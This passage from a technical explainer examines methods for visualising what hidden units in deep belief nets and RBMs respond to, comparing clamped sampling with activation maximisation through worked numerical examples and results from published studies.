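The 2x₁ comes from the first pixel's bias of −2 plus A's weight of 4, and the factor in brackets comes from B. The weights are 1.05 for the image (0, 0), 14.78 for (1, 0), 0.27 for (0, 1) and 21.09 for (1, 1). Dividing by their total, 37.18, turns them into probabilities. The first pixel is on in (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its probability of being on is (14.78 + 21.09)/37.18 = 0.96. The second pixel is on in (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its probability is (0.27 + 21.09)/37.18 = 0.57.

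| State of A | First pixel on | Second pixel on | B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Held at 1 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Switching on A raises the second pixel's probability of being on from 0.33 to 0.57, although A has no weight to that pixel. A makes the first pixel more likely to be on, which makes B more likely to be on, and B makes the second pixel more likely to be on. With A clamped on, the second pixel is on with probability σ(−2 + 3) = 0.73 when B is on and σ(−2) = 0.12 when B is off.

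The mean image (0.96, 0.57) correctly describes the inputs that occur when A is on in this model. Reading it as a filter would be misleading, because the second pixel doesn't affect A's response. In a net trained on digits, hundreds of other units can do what B does here and fill in the rest of an image around whatever the clamped unit detects.

### The model's prior, reweighted by the unit's response

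Bayes' rule states exactly how much of a clamped sample comes from the unit and how much from the rest of the model. There are two ways to write the joint probability of an image x and the event that the unit is on:

p(x, h = 1) = p(x) p(h = 1 | x) = p(h = 1) p(x | h = 1).

Dividing by p(h = 1) gives

p(x | h = 1) = p(x) p(h = 1 | x) / p(h = 1).

Here p(x) is the prior, the model's distribution over images when no unit is clamped, and p(h = 1 | x) is the unit's response to the image. The denominator is the same for every image. Clamped sampling therefore reweights the images the model would generate anyway in proportion to the unit's response to each.

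All three quantities can be calculated for the RBM above. Unit A is on in 95% of the model's samples, so p(h = 1) = 0.95.

| Image | Prior p(x) | Response p(A on given x) | Clamped p(x given A on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| (1, 0) | 0.384 | 0.98 | 0.397 |
| (0, 1) | 0.014 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| (1, 1) | 0.548 | 0.98 | 0.567 |

Unit A responds equally to (1, 0) and (1, 1), but (1, 1) appears 1.43 times as often in the clamped samples, the same ratio as in the prior. When two images produce the same response, their relative frequency in the samples depends only on the prior.

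The prior can also outweigh a large difference in response. Suppose one image switches a unit on with probability 1 and another with probability 0.1, but the second image is 1,000 times as probable under the model. The second image will then appear 100 times as often in the clamped samples. A few dozen samples would probably not include the image that drives the unit hardest.

Clamping also hides how often a unit is active. In an RBM, once A is fixed at 1, its bias adds the same amount to −E for every image, so it cancels when calculating the probabilities. If A had a bias of −6 instead of 0, it would be on in about 4% of the model's samples instead of 95%, but the clamped column of the table would be the same. To judge how selective a unit is, one has to compare the clamped images with images from the unclamped model, or with the unit held at 0. In the worked example, A is on so often that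 the mean image with nothing clamped, (0.93, 0.56), is almost the same as the clamped one.

Rearranging the identity gives p(h = 1 | x) ∝ p(x | h = 1)/p(x), so dividing the clamped probabilities by the prior would recover the unit's response. This division is infeasible in a large DBN because p(x) is intractable, as is the exact p(h = 1 | x) for units above the first hidden layer.

Erhan and colleagues use the same relation to show when clamped sampling and a search for the most activating input should agree. If nearly all the clamped samples are copies of one image x⁺, then p(x | h = 1) is close to zero for every other image, and so is the response. The mean of the samples and the most activating input are then both x⁺. More generally, the clamped distribution must be much more concentrated around x⁺ than the prior is. They note that a network's nonlinearities could easily make this assumption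 false. It is false in the case shown in the table, where the clamped distribution is about as spread out as the prior.

### What the samples looked like

Erhan and colleagues tried clamped sampling on deep belief nets trained on two sets of images. One set was an enlarged version of the MNIST digits, with 2.5 million examples made by randomly deforming the originals. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. For each net, they show rows of samples for six units from the second hidden layer. They also show mean images for 36 second-layer units in the digit net and 144 in the patch net.

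For the natural patches, the samples in each row were roughly variations on one pattern. For the digits, each unit seemed to have one or two modes, or clusters of similar images. The mean image looked like a digit or like two digits laid over each other.

The Bayes identity may explain why the samples were whole digits even if a unit detected something smaller. A net trained on MNIST assigns almost all its probability to complete digits, so an isolated pen stroke will hardly ever appear in the samples, however strongly it would activate the unit. A unit that detects a long vertical stroke on the right, for example, might produce complete 4s and 9s, and the viewer has to find the stroke they share. Erhan and colleagues describe sampling in much the same way, and note that searching for an activating input shows the viewer the feature itself but leaves them to imagine examples that contain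 it.

When a unit responds to two different patterns, the mean of its samples can activate it less than either pattern does. Suppose a model generates (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often, and contains the two-pixel unit |x₁ − x₂|, which is on exactly when the two pixels differ. With this unit clamped on, half of the samples are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), so the samples show both patterns that activate it. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey, which does not activate the unit at all.

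This problem became severe when the patches grew. At 20 by 20 pixels, the clamped distribution had many modes, and Erhan and colleagues could no longer interpret its mean. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and small patches have simple distributions, and they doubted that a unit in a net trained on much larger images would have a simple representation. They hoped that convolutional networks would make the method usable on large images.

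The evidence for one or two modes per unit is also fairly thin. Erhan and colleagues judged the samples by eye and say they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. A chain that mixes poorly would produce rows of similar images too, because it would stay near one mode and miss the others. Restarting the chain from several random states would help distinguish a unit with one mode from a chain stuck in one of several. The many modes found in the larger patches do show that the procedure could detect more than one or two.

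The prior's influence is sometimes useful. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, trained RBMs on families of related proteins, with the amino acid at each site as the input. In one family, a hidden unit had large weights in the loop that binds to trypsin, a digestive enzyme, and appeared to separate the proteins that inhibit trypsin from those that don't. They then generated new sequences with hidden units set to chosen levels, to turn some features up and others down. The prior helps a designer here by making the rest of the sequence plausible. They relied on the trypsin unit's weights, its inputs from known proteins and published mutation experiments to explain what it responds to.

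### Switching all the other units off

If the other hidden units cause the confusion, one can switch them off. In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) set one hidden unit of an RBM to 1 and all the others to 0. The probability that pixel i is on is then σ(aᵢ + wᵢⱼ), which can be computed without sampling. In the worked example, with A on and B off, the pixel probabilities are (0.88, 0.12). They also subtract σ(aᵢ), the probability with every hidden unit off, which is 0.12 for both pixels. This leaves (0.76, 0) for A, which correctly excludes the second pixel.

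This picture is the unit's filter expressed as probabilities. It doesn't show which combinations of units occur in practice, and the model may almost never produce a state with one unit on and all the others off.

Kobayashi and Watanabe applied this method to an RBM with 2,048 hidden units, trained on keyboard music by J. S. Bach. Each input was a black-and-white image of two bars of music, with pitch on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. They hoped to find units for chords or short phrases, like the pen strokes that units trained on digits often show. Across all the hidden units, they saw pitch patterns about as long as a sixteenth note, but no recognisable chords and hardly any melodic phrases.

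Clamped sampling might not have done better on this model. Ordinary Gibbs sampling, with nothing clamped, produced images that looked like noise from a random starting state and only sparse horizontal traces from a blank one. Kobayashi and Watanabe obtained recognisable music only after changing the sampling rule so that each step switched on the most probable pixels and allowed one more pixel than the step before. That music contained chords, including E major and B major triads. They suggest that the model may encode chords in several hidden units acting together, in which case no picture of a single unit would show a chord.

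## What is approximate in the deep belief net method

Clamped sampling relies on several approximations to estimate p(x | unit on) in a deep belief net (DBN). Some distort the samples, and others affect whether the samples describe the unit that the network uses when it processes an image. Researchers have measured several of the resulting errors, but nearly always for a whole model rather than for the picture of one unit.

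### The upward pass and explaining away

In a single restricted Boltzmann machine, a hidden unit's activation equals its probability of being on. In a deep belief net (DBN) with several layers, computing this probability exactly would require summing over every possible state of a hidden layer, so researchers approximate it with the ordinary forward computation. This treats the units in a layer as independent of each other given the layer below, which is usually not true in a DBN.

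Hinton and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a house that jumps, either because a truck hit it or because of an earthquake. The truck and earthquake units each have a bias of −10, so the odds against each turning on are about 22,000 to 1. The jump unit has a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 from each cause. If one cause is active, the jump unit's total input is 0, so the probability of a jump is 0.5.

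| Truck | Earthquake | Prior, relative to neither | Probability of a jump | Probability given a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| On | Off | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 0.000045 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On | On | 0.000000002 | 1 | 0.00005 |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the total. If the house has jumped, each cause has a probability of about 0.5. If we then learn that a truck hit the house, an earthquake becomes very unlikely again, because the truck already accounts for the jump. This effect is called explaining away. An upward pass that gave each cause the correct probability of 0.5 but treated them as independent would assign 0.25 to every row, making "both" about 5,500 times too likely.

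Two first-layer units with similar filters can compete in the same way to account for a single pen stroke. If the upward pass turns both on, a second-layer unit that detects the combination may become active on images for which the generative model would almost never activate it.

The forward computation also passes each unit's probability to the next layer, instead of a random state of 0 or 1. This approximation seems to do little harm. When Hinton and colleagues classified digits, a single random upward pass gave an error rate about half a percentage point higher than a pass with probabilities. Averaging 20 random passes removed almost all of the difference.

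### Complementary priors

Explaining away comes from one term in the formula for generating an image. For a layer of sigmoid units,

p(x | h) = exp(Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ) / Ω(h), with Ω(h) = Πᵢ (1 + exp(aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)).

For a fixed image, the numerator splits into a separate factor for each hidden unit, but Ω(h) doesn't, because each of its factors depends on all the hidden units. By Bayes' rule, p(h | x) is proportional to p(x | h) p(h). If the prior p(h) equals Ω(h) times a separate factor for each hidden unit, Ω(h) cancels and the hidden units are independent given the image. Hinton and colleagues call such a prior complementary.

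The house would have a complementary prior if each cause occurred alone with probability 4.1 in a billion and both occurred together with probability 2.1 in a billion. Given a jump, all four rows of the table would then have a probability of 0.25, and the independent upward pass would be exact. A truck would hit the house during a third of all earthquakes but almost never otherwise. This positive correlation in the prior cancels the negative correlation that explaining away produces.

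Every RBM has a complementary prior. Summing its joint distribution over the pixels gives p(h) ∝ exp(Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ) Ω(h), which has the required form. Hinton and colleagues also show that an RBM is equivalent to an infinitely deep belief net with the same weights at every level. In that net, the layers above each layer supply its complementary prior.

Adding a second RBM with its own weights replaces the old prior over the first hidden layer with the new RBM's distribution, but the bottom weights stay fixed, so Ω(h) no longer cancels. If the second RBM learned that trucks and earthquakes were independent, the probability of both given a jump would fall to 0.00005, but the upward pass would still give 0.25. Hinton and colleagues knowingly accept this error, but prove that learning the higher weights can't reduce a certain lower bound on the log-probability of the training data, provided each layer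 is learned by maximum likelihood.

### Measuring the error of the upward pass

The same bound provides a way to measure the error. Let Q(h | x) be the distribution that the upward pass assigns to the first hidden layer. The difference between the true log-probability of an image and the bound is

log p(x) − bound = Σₕ Q(h | x) log [Q(h | x)/p(h | x)].

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the upward pass is exact. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

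Murray and Salakhutdinov, in *Evaluating probabilities under high-dimensional latent variable models*, estimated both quantities on the left for two-layer nets. For a net trained on MNIST digits, the average bound was −86.22 and the estimated log-probability was −84.55, a difference of less than 2 nats. For a net trained on 20-by-20-pixel patches of natural images, the figures were −583.73 and −563.39, a difference of more than 20 nats.

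For comparison, assigning 0.25 to every row in the house example, when the true probabilities are those in the table, produces a divergence of 4.0 nats. On average, the digit net's first layer, with 500 units, had less than half the error of a single truck-and-earthquake pair, and the patch net's first layer, with 2,000 units, had the error of about five such pairs. The upward pass was probably good enough for most units in the digit net, but the patch net is more concerning. In both nets, the error could still be concentrated in a few units. The true differences may also be somewhat larger, because Murray and Salakhutdinov's method tends to underestimate the log-probability.

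Checking a single unit takes little computation. When a DBN generates an image, it also generates a state for each hidden unit, so one can record whether the unit was on and then run the image back up through the net. Among images that give the unit an activation near 0.7, it should have been on about 70% of the time. If it was on only 20% of the time, the unit behaves differently in the clamped samples than in the forward computation.

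### Training by contrastive divergence

A sampler can show what a DBN has learned about images, but not where it has learned them wrongly. The exact learning rule for an RBM changes each weight in proportion to the difference between two averages,

average of xᵢhⱼ over the data − average of xᵢhⱼ over the model's samples.

Estimating the second average would require a long Gibbs chain at every update. Contrastive divergence, the usual training method, instead starts the chain at training images and runs it for only a few steps, often one.

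Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, measured the effect of this approximation. Computing a log-probability requires the normalising constant Z, which they estimated by starting from an RBM with zero weights, whose Z has a simple formula, and tracking how Z changed as they gradually scaled the weights up to their trained values. For three RBMs with 20 or 25 hidden units, they could also calculate Z exactly, and the estimates of log Z were off by 0.02, 0.16 and 1.11. They then compared larger models, each with 500 units in the first hidden layer. The second-layer figures in the table are lower bounds.

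| Gibbs steps per update | RBM alone | With a second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −125.53 | −100.64 |
| 3 | −105.50 | −98.29 |
| Rising from 1 to 25 | −86.34 | −86.22 |

These are average log-probabilities of test images. The first and last RBMs differ by 39 nats, so the better-trained one assigned a typical test digit about 10¹⁷ times as much probability as the other. Its samples also looked much more like real handwriting.

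The training chains start at real images and run briefly, so they may never reach patterns that are far from the data but to which the model wrongly assigns a high probability. *Mode-Assisted Unsupervised Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2020) calls these patterns spurious modes and notes that contrastive divergence has difficulty finding and removing them. A clamped chain that starts from a random state could settle in one. Its samples would then correctly show what the model generates with the unit on, but they would not resemble any input the network receives.

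Running the chain for longer doesn't solve this. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, explain that an RBM trained with short chains can produce realistic images even though its long-run distribution is far from the data. As such a chain runs longer, it gets closer to the true p(x | unit on), but its images may become less realistic. Béreux and colleagues add that this mismatch makes the model's parameters harder to interpret.

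Good-looking samples don't prove that a model is good. Salakhutdinov and Murray found that images from a simple mixture model looked better than those from the RBM trained with three steps, although the RBM predicted test images far better. Theis, Gerwinn and colleagues (2010) found in *In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough* that a DBN for natural images, which others had judged mainly by its samples, was worse than even simple mixture models. Murray and Salakhutdinov's patch DBN also did worse than a mixture model, scoring −563.39 against −502.30 for a mixture of factor analysers, which combines 50 simple distributions.

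The deep belief net pictures in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* depend on how the nets were trained. Erhan and colleagues used contrastive divergence and chose the settings by classification error for digits and by reconstruction error for image patches, not by how well the net modelled the data. They also found that different learning rates led to qualitatively different features.

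### Leaving out the upper layers

Erhan and colleagues discard the layers above the clamped unit, which replaces the full DBN's distribution over that unit's layer with the one defined by the RBM just below. The upper layers are meant to improve that distribution, so the shortened net may turn on other units that are rarely on with the clamped unit in the full net.

In the two-pixel RBM example, unit B is on 74% of the time when A is clamped on, and the mean image is (0.96, 0.57). Suppose further layers above this RBM made B come on with A only 20% of the time. The mean image in the full net would then be (0.90, 0.24), so sampling without those layers would more than double the apparent brightness of the second pixel.

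Discarding layers is probably safest when the remaining net already models the data well. In Salakhutdinov and Murray's table, adding a second layer raised the average log-probability by at least 25 nats for the RBM trained with one step and at least 7 nats for the one trained with three, so discarding that layer would lose a lot. For the best-trained RBM, they could not say with confidence that the second layer helped at all. Theis and colleagues likewise found that extra layers add little if each layer is trained well enough. These results are averages over all images, though, so discarding a layer could still considerably change the inputs that accompany one particular unit.

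One can also avoid the approximation by generating images from the full net, recording the unit's state on the way down, and keeping the images for which it was on. If the unit is on in 5% of samples, 2,000 images yield about 100 usable ones. Units that are rarely on require many more images.

### A chain that misses modes

Slow mixing makes a unit look more selective than it is. Erhan and colleagues took an image every 100 iterations, so a row of ten images spans 900 iterations. If a unit has two modes and the chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its current mode at each iteration, about 41% of such rows will show only one mode, with no sign of the other.

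Results on mixing in ordinary RBMs also apply to clamped chains, because holding a hidden unit at 1 adds its weights to the biases of the layer below and leaves an RBM with one fewer hidden unit.

How quickly alternating Gibbs sampling mixes depends heavily on the weights. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, prove that it mixes quickly if every connection has a positive weight above some fixed minimum and no bias is negative. The number of steps then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units, however large the weights are. With negative weights beyond a critical strength, mixing can take exponentially long, and sampling is NP-hard, so no other method is likely to be fast in the worst case either. *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) describes a simple family of RBMs with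 one parameter, whose mixing time grows logarithmically with size on one side of a critical parameter value and exponentially on the other. Trained filters usually contain both positive and negative weights, so these theorems don't settle how a particular net will behave.

Experiments suggest that digits are a relatively easy case. According to Béreux and colleagues, running more steps is enough to obtain good RBMs for the full MNIST set, but not for strongly clustered data, such as human genome data or even MNIST restricted to 0s and 1s, because a chain rarely crosses between separate groups. Clamping could create the same difficulty in an otherwise easy model. If a unit is on for two unlike groups of digits and off for everything in between, the clamped distribution will have separate clusters even though the full distribution doesn't.

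Even very long gaps between samples may be too short. Salakhutdinov and Murray sampled from an RBM with 25 hidden units, running the chain for 10,000 steps between samples. That is 100 times the gap Erhan and colleagues used, although the two nets are too different to compare directly. Salakhutdinov and Murray's estimate of a log ratio of two normalising constants still differed from the exact value by 0.31, slightly more than three standard errors. They suspected that the chain had missed some modes.

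Better samplers exist, but progress has been slow. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* described several attempts to help the chain escape by temporarily flattening the distribution, and concluded that none had yet been clearly shown to solve the problem. In *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021) found that on several models they could analyse exactly, alternating Gibbs sampling was no more efficient than Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes small changes to the image and accepts or rejects them.

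Béreux and colleagues save copies of the RBM from several stages of training, run a chain on each and swap states between the chains. Chains on the early copies move easily between modes, because the modes have not yet separated, and the swaps pass that variety on to the final model's chain. This method outperformed the earlier samplers they tested. Applying it to a single unit would require clamping that unit in every copy, and the unit might represent something different early in training.

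*Deep Tempering* trains extra layers on top of an RBM to exploit the better mixing in deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues' procedure instead discards the upper layers, where a chain would mix best.

### Replacing the chain with a single downward pass

One way to avoid the chain and save computation is to switch off all the other units in the clamped unit's layer, as Kobayashi and Watanabe did, and compute the layers below once. For unit A in the example RBM, this gives (0.88, 0.12) instead of (0.96, 0.57), which greatly understates how often the second pixel is on when A is on.

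If a layer has 499 other units and each is independently on 10% of the time, the probability that all of them are off is about 10⁻²³. The lower layers never received such a state during training, so the picture may depend on how the net behaves far outside its normal range.

In a net with several layers, passing down probabilities instead of random states adds another error. For example, a pixel might have a bias of −8 and a weight of 10 from a unit that is on half the time. The pixel is on with probability 0.88 when the unit is on and almost never when it is off, so its true average is 0.44. Passing down the value 0.5 instead gives σ(−3) = 0.05. Drawing many random states on the way down and averaging the resulting images fixes this error, but it still leaves all the other units in the clamped unit's layer off.

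### Replacing the samples with their mean

The mean image has the smallest average squared distance to the samples, but it may not resemble any of them, as with the grey mean for the two-pixel unit. This error is the easiest to detect because one can run the mean image through the network. If it activates the unit much less than the individual samples do, it is a poor summary.

Principal component analysis can often recover what the mean hides. It finds the direction along which the samples vary most. For the two-pixel unit this direction is (1, −1)/√2, and the standard deviation along it is 1/√2. Moving one standard deviation either way from the mean gives

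(0.5, 0.5) ± (0.5, −0.5),

which is exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). With more than two modes, a single direction is no longer enough, and it is better to sort the samples into groups of similar images and average each group separately. Neither remedy can recover a mode that the chain never visited.

### After supervised fine-tuning

The usual supervised fine-tuning does not preserve the generative model. One could still put the fine-tuned weights into the sampling formulas, but there would be no reason to expect the resulting images to look like the data or to show what the unit now responds to.

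The obvious substitute is to sample from the net as it was before fine-tuning and assume that the unit still responds to the same things. One can test this by comparing the unit's activations on the same real images before and after fine-tuning. If the ranking of the images by activation is very different, the old samples don't show what the fine-tuned unit responds to.

Fine-tuning can preserve the generative model. Hinton and colleagues used the up-down algorithm, which keeps separate weights for recognising images and for generating them. An upward pass supplies hidden states for training the generative weights, and a downward pass supplies generated states for training the recognition weights. With the same 44,000 training images, this reduced the test error from 2.49% to 1.39%, and the net could still generate digits. However, the recognition weights are no longer the generative weights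 used in reverse, so even in the first layer, how well a unit's activation agrees with the images it helps generate depends on training.

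## Searching for the input that activates a unit most

Clamped sampling depends on a generative model, and most of its errors come from that model or from the chain that samples it. Someone who only wants to know what drives a unit needs neither, because they can compute the unit's activation for any input with a forward pass and search for the input that maximises it. Erhan and colleagues proposed this method in 2009 and called it activation maximisation.

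A simple approach is to pick out the training or test images that activate a unit most. This requires deciding how many images to keep and how to combine them, and it is often hard to see which part of an image matters. But the search doesn't have to be limited to existing images.

### Climbing the gradient

Let h(x) be the unit's activation before the nonlinearity, with the network's weights fixed. Activation maximisation looks for

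x* = argmax h(x), subject to ||x|| = ρ,

where "argmax" means the input at which h is largest. For a first-layer unit, the answer is the filter scaled to length ρ. For higher units there is generally no formula, so one searches step by step:

1. Start from a random input and rescale it to length ρ.
2. Run the forward computation to get h(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇h(x) with respect to the input.
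4. Replace x with x + η∇h(x), where η is a small step size.
5. Rescale x to length ρ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Training software already computes gradients by working backwards through the layers, and step 3 can use the same procedure. The method works on any network with such gradients, including autoencoders and classifiers. It also works on a deep belief net (DBN) after supervised fine-tuning, when clamped sampling no longer works. Erhan and colleagues report that the search still converged on networks trained with labels, and that the pictures again grew more complicated in higher layers.

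The two-pixel unit, y = |x₁ − x₂|, is small enough to follow by hand. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.5, the starting point (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.98, 0.22) after rescaling. The first pixel is brighter, so the gradient is (1, −1).

| Steps taken | Input (x₁, x₂) | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.98, 0.22) | 0.76 |
| 1 | (0.98, −0.19) | 1.17 |
| 2 | (0.91, −0.42) | 1.33 |
| 3 | (0.84, −0.55) | 1.38 |
| 4 | (0.79, −0.62) | 1.40 |

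The input approaches (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71), where y = √2 ≈ 1.41. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.9) would instead approach (−1, 1)/√2, which gives the same activation. Which maximum the search finds depends only on where it starts. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) finds neither, because both ReLU units are off there. Most software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so the gradient is zero and the input never changes.

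In general, gradient ascent is only guaranteed to find a local maximum, an input that activates the unit more than nearby inputs do but perhaps less than some distant input. Erhan and colleagues suggest three ways to handle a unit with several maxima: average them, keep the highest, or display them all. The two-pixel unit's maxima average to (0, 0), a blank picture, and they are equally high, so keeping just one would be arbitrary. Displaying both is the only option that describes this unit correctly.

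### The picture is a sum of filters after all

The search stops where a step along the gradient, followed by rescaling, leads back to the same input. This happens when the gradient lies along x itself, since any sideways component would turn x towards a better input. Take a second-layer unit h(x) = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …, where sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ·x). At the maximum, x* is then proportional to

v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + v₂s₂(1 − s₂)w₂ + …, with every sᵢ computed at x*.

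Activation maximisation therefore also produces a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but its weights, unlike those in the older summed picture, depend on the slopes at x*. The same reasoning applies to ReLU, so the two-pixel unit no longer gives a blank picture. At (1, −1)/√2 the slopes are 1 and 0, so the filter (1, −1) remains and the opposite filter disappears instead of cancelling it.

The slopes of the sigmoids depend on how large the input is, so the input the search finds can depend on ρ. A short input keeps the sigmoids near the middle of their range, while a long one saturates many of them. Setting ρ to the average length of the training images keeps the units in the range where they normally operate, although no value of ρ is the correct one.

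### Digits, patches and nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues chose ρ this way in their experiments. They used the deformed digits and the 12-by-12-pixel image patches from their sampling experiments. On each dataset, they trained a stacked denoising autoencoder and a DBN with three hidden layers. They corrupted the autoencoder's training images by setting a random group of pixels to 0 or 1. Each layer of the autoencoder after the first trains on the activations of the layer below, as in a DBN.

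Every search started from random noise, with each pixel drawn independently between 0 and 1. One step size worked for all the units in a layer. Pixel values could go outside 0 to 1 during the search. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping them within that range for the digits, but the results were worse, and they argue that a picture meant to be read like a filter need not be a valid image.

They ran nine searches per unit from different random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. A third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the pixels, so one would expect many local maxima. They write that either they were consistently lucky or the units' responses tend to have a single peak, at least in networks trained on such data.

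Reaching the same peak from nine starts is only limited evidence that no other peak exists. If 10% of starts lead to a second peak, nine starts will all miss it 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The starts were also similar to each other. Noise with pixels between 0 and 1 contains a large share of uniform grey, so two such images of 784 pixels are typically only about 41 degrees apart, while two random directions in that space would be nearly at right angles. Starting from noise that also contains negative values would test a much larger part of input space. Even so, the agreement shows that the search gives repeatable answers.

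In a second check, the researchers tested whether each pattern was specific to the unit it was found for. They fed each pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly every unit in the comparison responded. After they corrected for units that respond to almost everything, the strongest responses were mostly from units shown their own patterns.

All the patterns have the same length, so if the search for unit 5 found the maximum, no other unit's pattern could have activated unit 5 more. But the others activated it much less, which means that the searches did not all converge on a generic image that excites the whole layer. Such overlap does occur in larger networks. Nguyen and colleagues describe an image classifier in which maximising the unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates the unit for "impala". To find what is special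 about a unit, they recommend maximising its activation relative to the others in its layer.

The pictures from the third layer were complex but looked interpretable. Some pictures from the networks trained on digits resembled digits, but not quite any particular one. In the autoencoder trained on natural patches, the second and third layers contained units that detect corners, among other things. The two kinds of network had learned quite different features from the same data.

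On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer agreed, and the mean of the clamped samples became unreadable. Erhan and colleagues attribute both failures to the complexity of the input distribution.

That explanation fits clamped sampling better than it fits the search. Clamped samples follow the input distribution directly, so more kinds of patch mean more modes to average. The input distribution affects the search only through the trained weights. If the search gives several different answers, the unit may have several preferred patterns, and one could display them all. The number of pixels is not decisive either, since Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often lead to similar images in far larger convolutional networks too.

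### When sampling and searching agree

Clamping a unit in a DBN and searching for the input that maximises its activation give the same image if the model generates only one image, x⁺, whenever the unit is on. Erhan and colleagues' argument for this also assumes that the unit's output equals p(h = 1 | x), which is only approximately true above the first hidden layer. It further assumes that the search reaches the global maximum and that x⁺ has the same length, ρ, as the inputs searched.

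The premise of a single image is by far the most demanding. Taken literally, it means that no other image ever switches the unit on, so the unit cannot be on more often than x⁺ occurs:

p(h = 1) = p(x⁺) p(h = 1 | x⁺) ≤ p(x⁺).

For a unit that is on for 5% of the model's images, the argument requires a single image to make up at least 5% of everything the model generates. A looser version lets a tight cluster of similar images make up that share. A unit that responds only to upright 1s might come close to this, unlike one that detects a stroke shared by 4s and 9s.

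When the clamped samples are more varied than this, Bayes' rule shows what each method displays instead. Since p(h = 1) is the same for every image, the search finds the image with the largest ratio

p(x | h = 1) / p(x),

that is, the image whose probability rises by the largest factor when one clamps the unit. The samples mostly show images for which p(x | h = 1) itself is large. Suppose a unit is on 5% of the time and detects a vertical stroke. A stroke with nothing around it switches the unit on with probability 0.99, but the model generates such an image only once in a billion samples. A particular 4 that contains the stroke switches the unit on with probability 0.6 and occurs once in a thousand. Clamping multiplies the probability of the stroke by 19.8 and that of the 4 by only 12, so the search prefers the stroke. In the clamped samples, however, the 4 is still about 600,000 times as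 common.

The two methods differ here because of the prior p(x). Nguyen and colleagues point out that searching without a prior amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. Under this uniform prior, the ratio and p(x | h = 1) reach their maximum at the same image, so the most probable clamped sample would also be the most activating input. The mean of the samples could still differ from that image, as it does for the two-pixel unit.

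### The generative route and the forward route

Erhan and colleagues compared three methods on the second layer of their DBNs. On the digits, clamped sampling produced whole digits, activation maximisation produced parts of digits, and summed filters produced fragments of those parts. Many of the pictures of the same unit still had something in common.

They judged the pictures only by eye and preferred the sharper ones from activation maximisation. Sharpness is a poor measure of how well a picture shows what a unit does, because a sharp picture can leave out half of it. The unit's activation would be an unfair measure, since activation maximisation is designed to produce high activations and clamped sampling is not.

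The two main routes differ in what they require as well as in what they show.

| | Clamped sampling | Activation maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A model that can generate inputs with the unit held on | A network with gradients from the unit back to the input |
| Settings | Number of samples and the gap between them | Limit on the input, step size, stopping rule, number of starts |
| Assumes | The model resembles the data, and the chain visits every mode | The search finds the highest maximum, and an extreme input is informative |
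| Shows | Typical inputs that accompany the unit's activity | An input that drives the unit hard, whether or not it could occur |
| Two-pixel unit | Both patterns in the samples, but a grey mean | One of the two patterns in each run |
| RBM unit with weights (4, 0) | Mean image (0.96, 0.57) | (ρ, 0) |

The last row comes from the small restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) in which another hidden unit tended to brighten the second pixel. The search correctly sets that pixel to zero, because it has no effect on the unit's activation. The search's result, (ρ, 0), is better for showing what the unit detects, and (0.96, 0.57) is better for showing what images look like when the unit is on.

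The upward pass in a deep belief network (DBN) is approximate. If the unit is treated as a hidden cause in the generative model, the search therefore maximises only an approximation to the right quantity. If the network is used as a classifier, the forward activation is itself the quantity of interest, so the search's objective is exact. Most modern networks have no generative model, so only the second view applies to them.

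Sampling has nevertheless returned, with a separate generative model supplying the images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a distribution q(x) that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images p(x) while keeping the average activation s(x) above a chosen level. If they measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, written KL(q‖p), the solution is

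q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where a higher required activation means a larger β. Clamped sampling is a special case. Setting s(x) = log p(h = 1 | x) and β = 1 gives p(x) p(h = 1 | x), which is proportional to p(x | h = 1). As β grows, q concentrates on the most activating images that p allows, so β moves the picture gradually from typical inputs towards extreme ones.

For the two-pixel unit with four equally likely images, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each image has a probability of 0.25 at β = 0. At β = 3, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a probability of 0.476 each, and the other two share the remaining 0.048. Both preferred patterns remain among the samples however large β becomes, whereas a single search finds only one. But if (1, 0) were ten times as common as (0, 1) under p, it would also appear ten times as often in the samples at every β, even though the unit responds equally to both.

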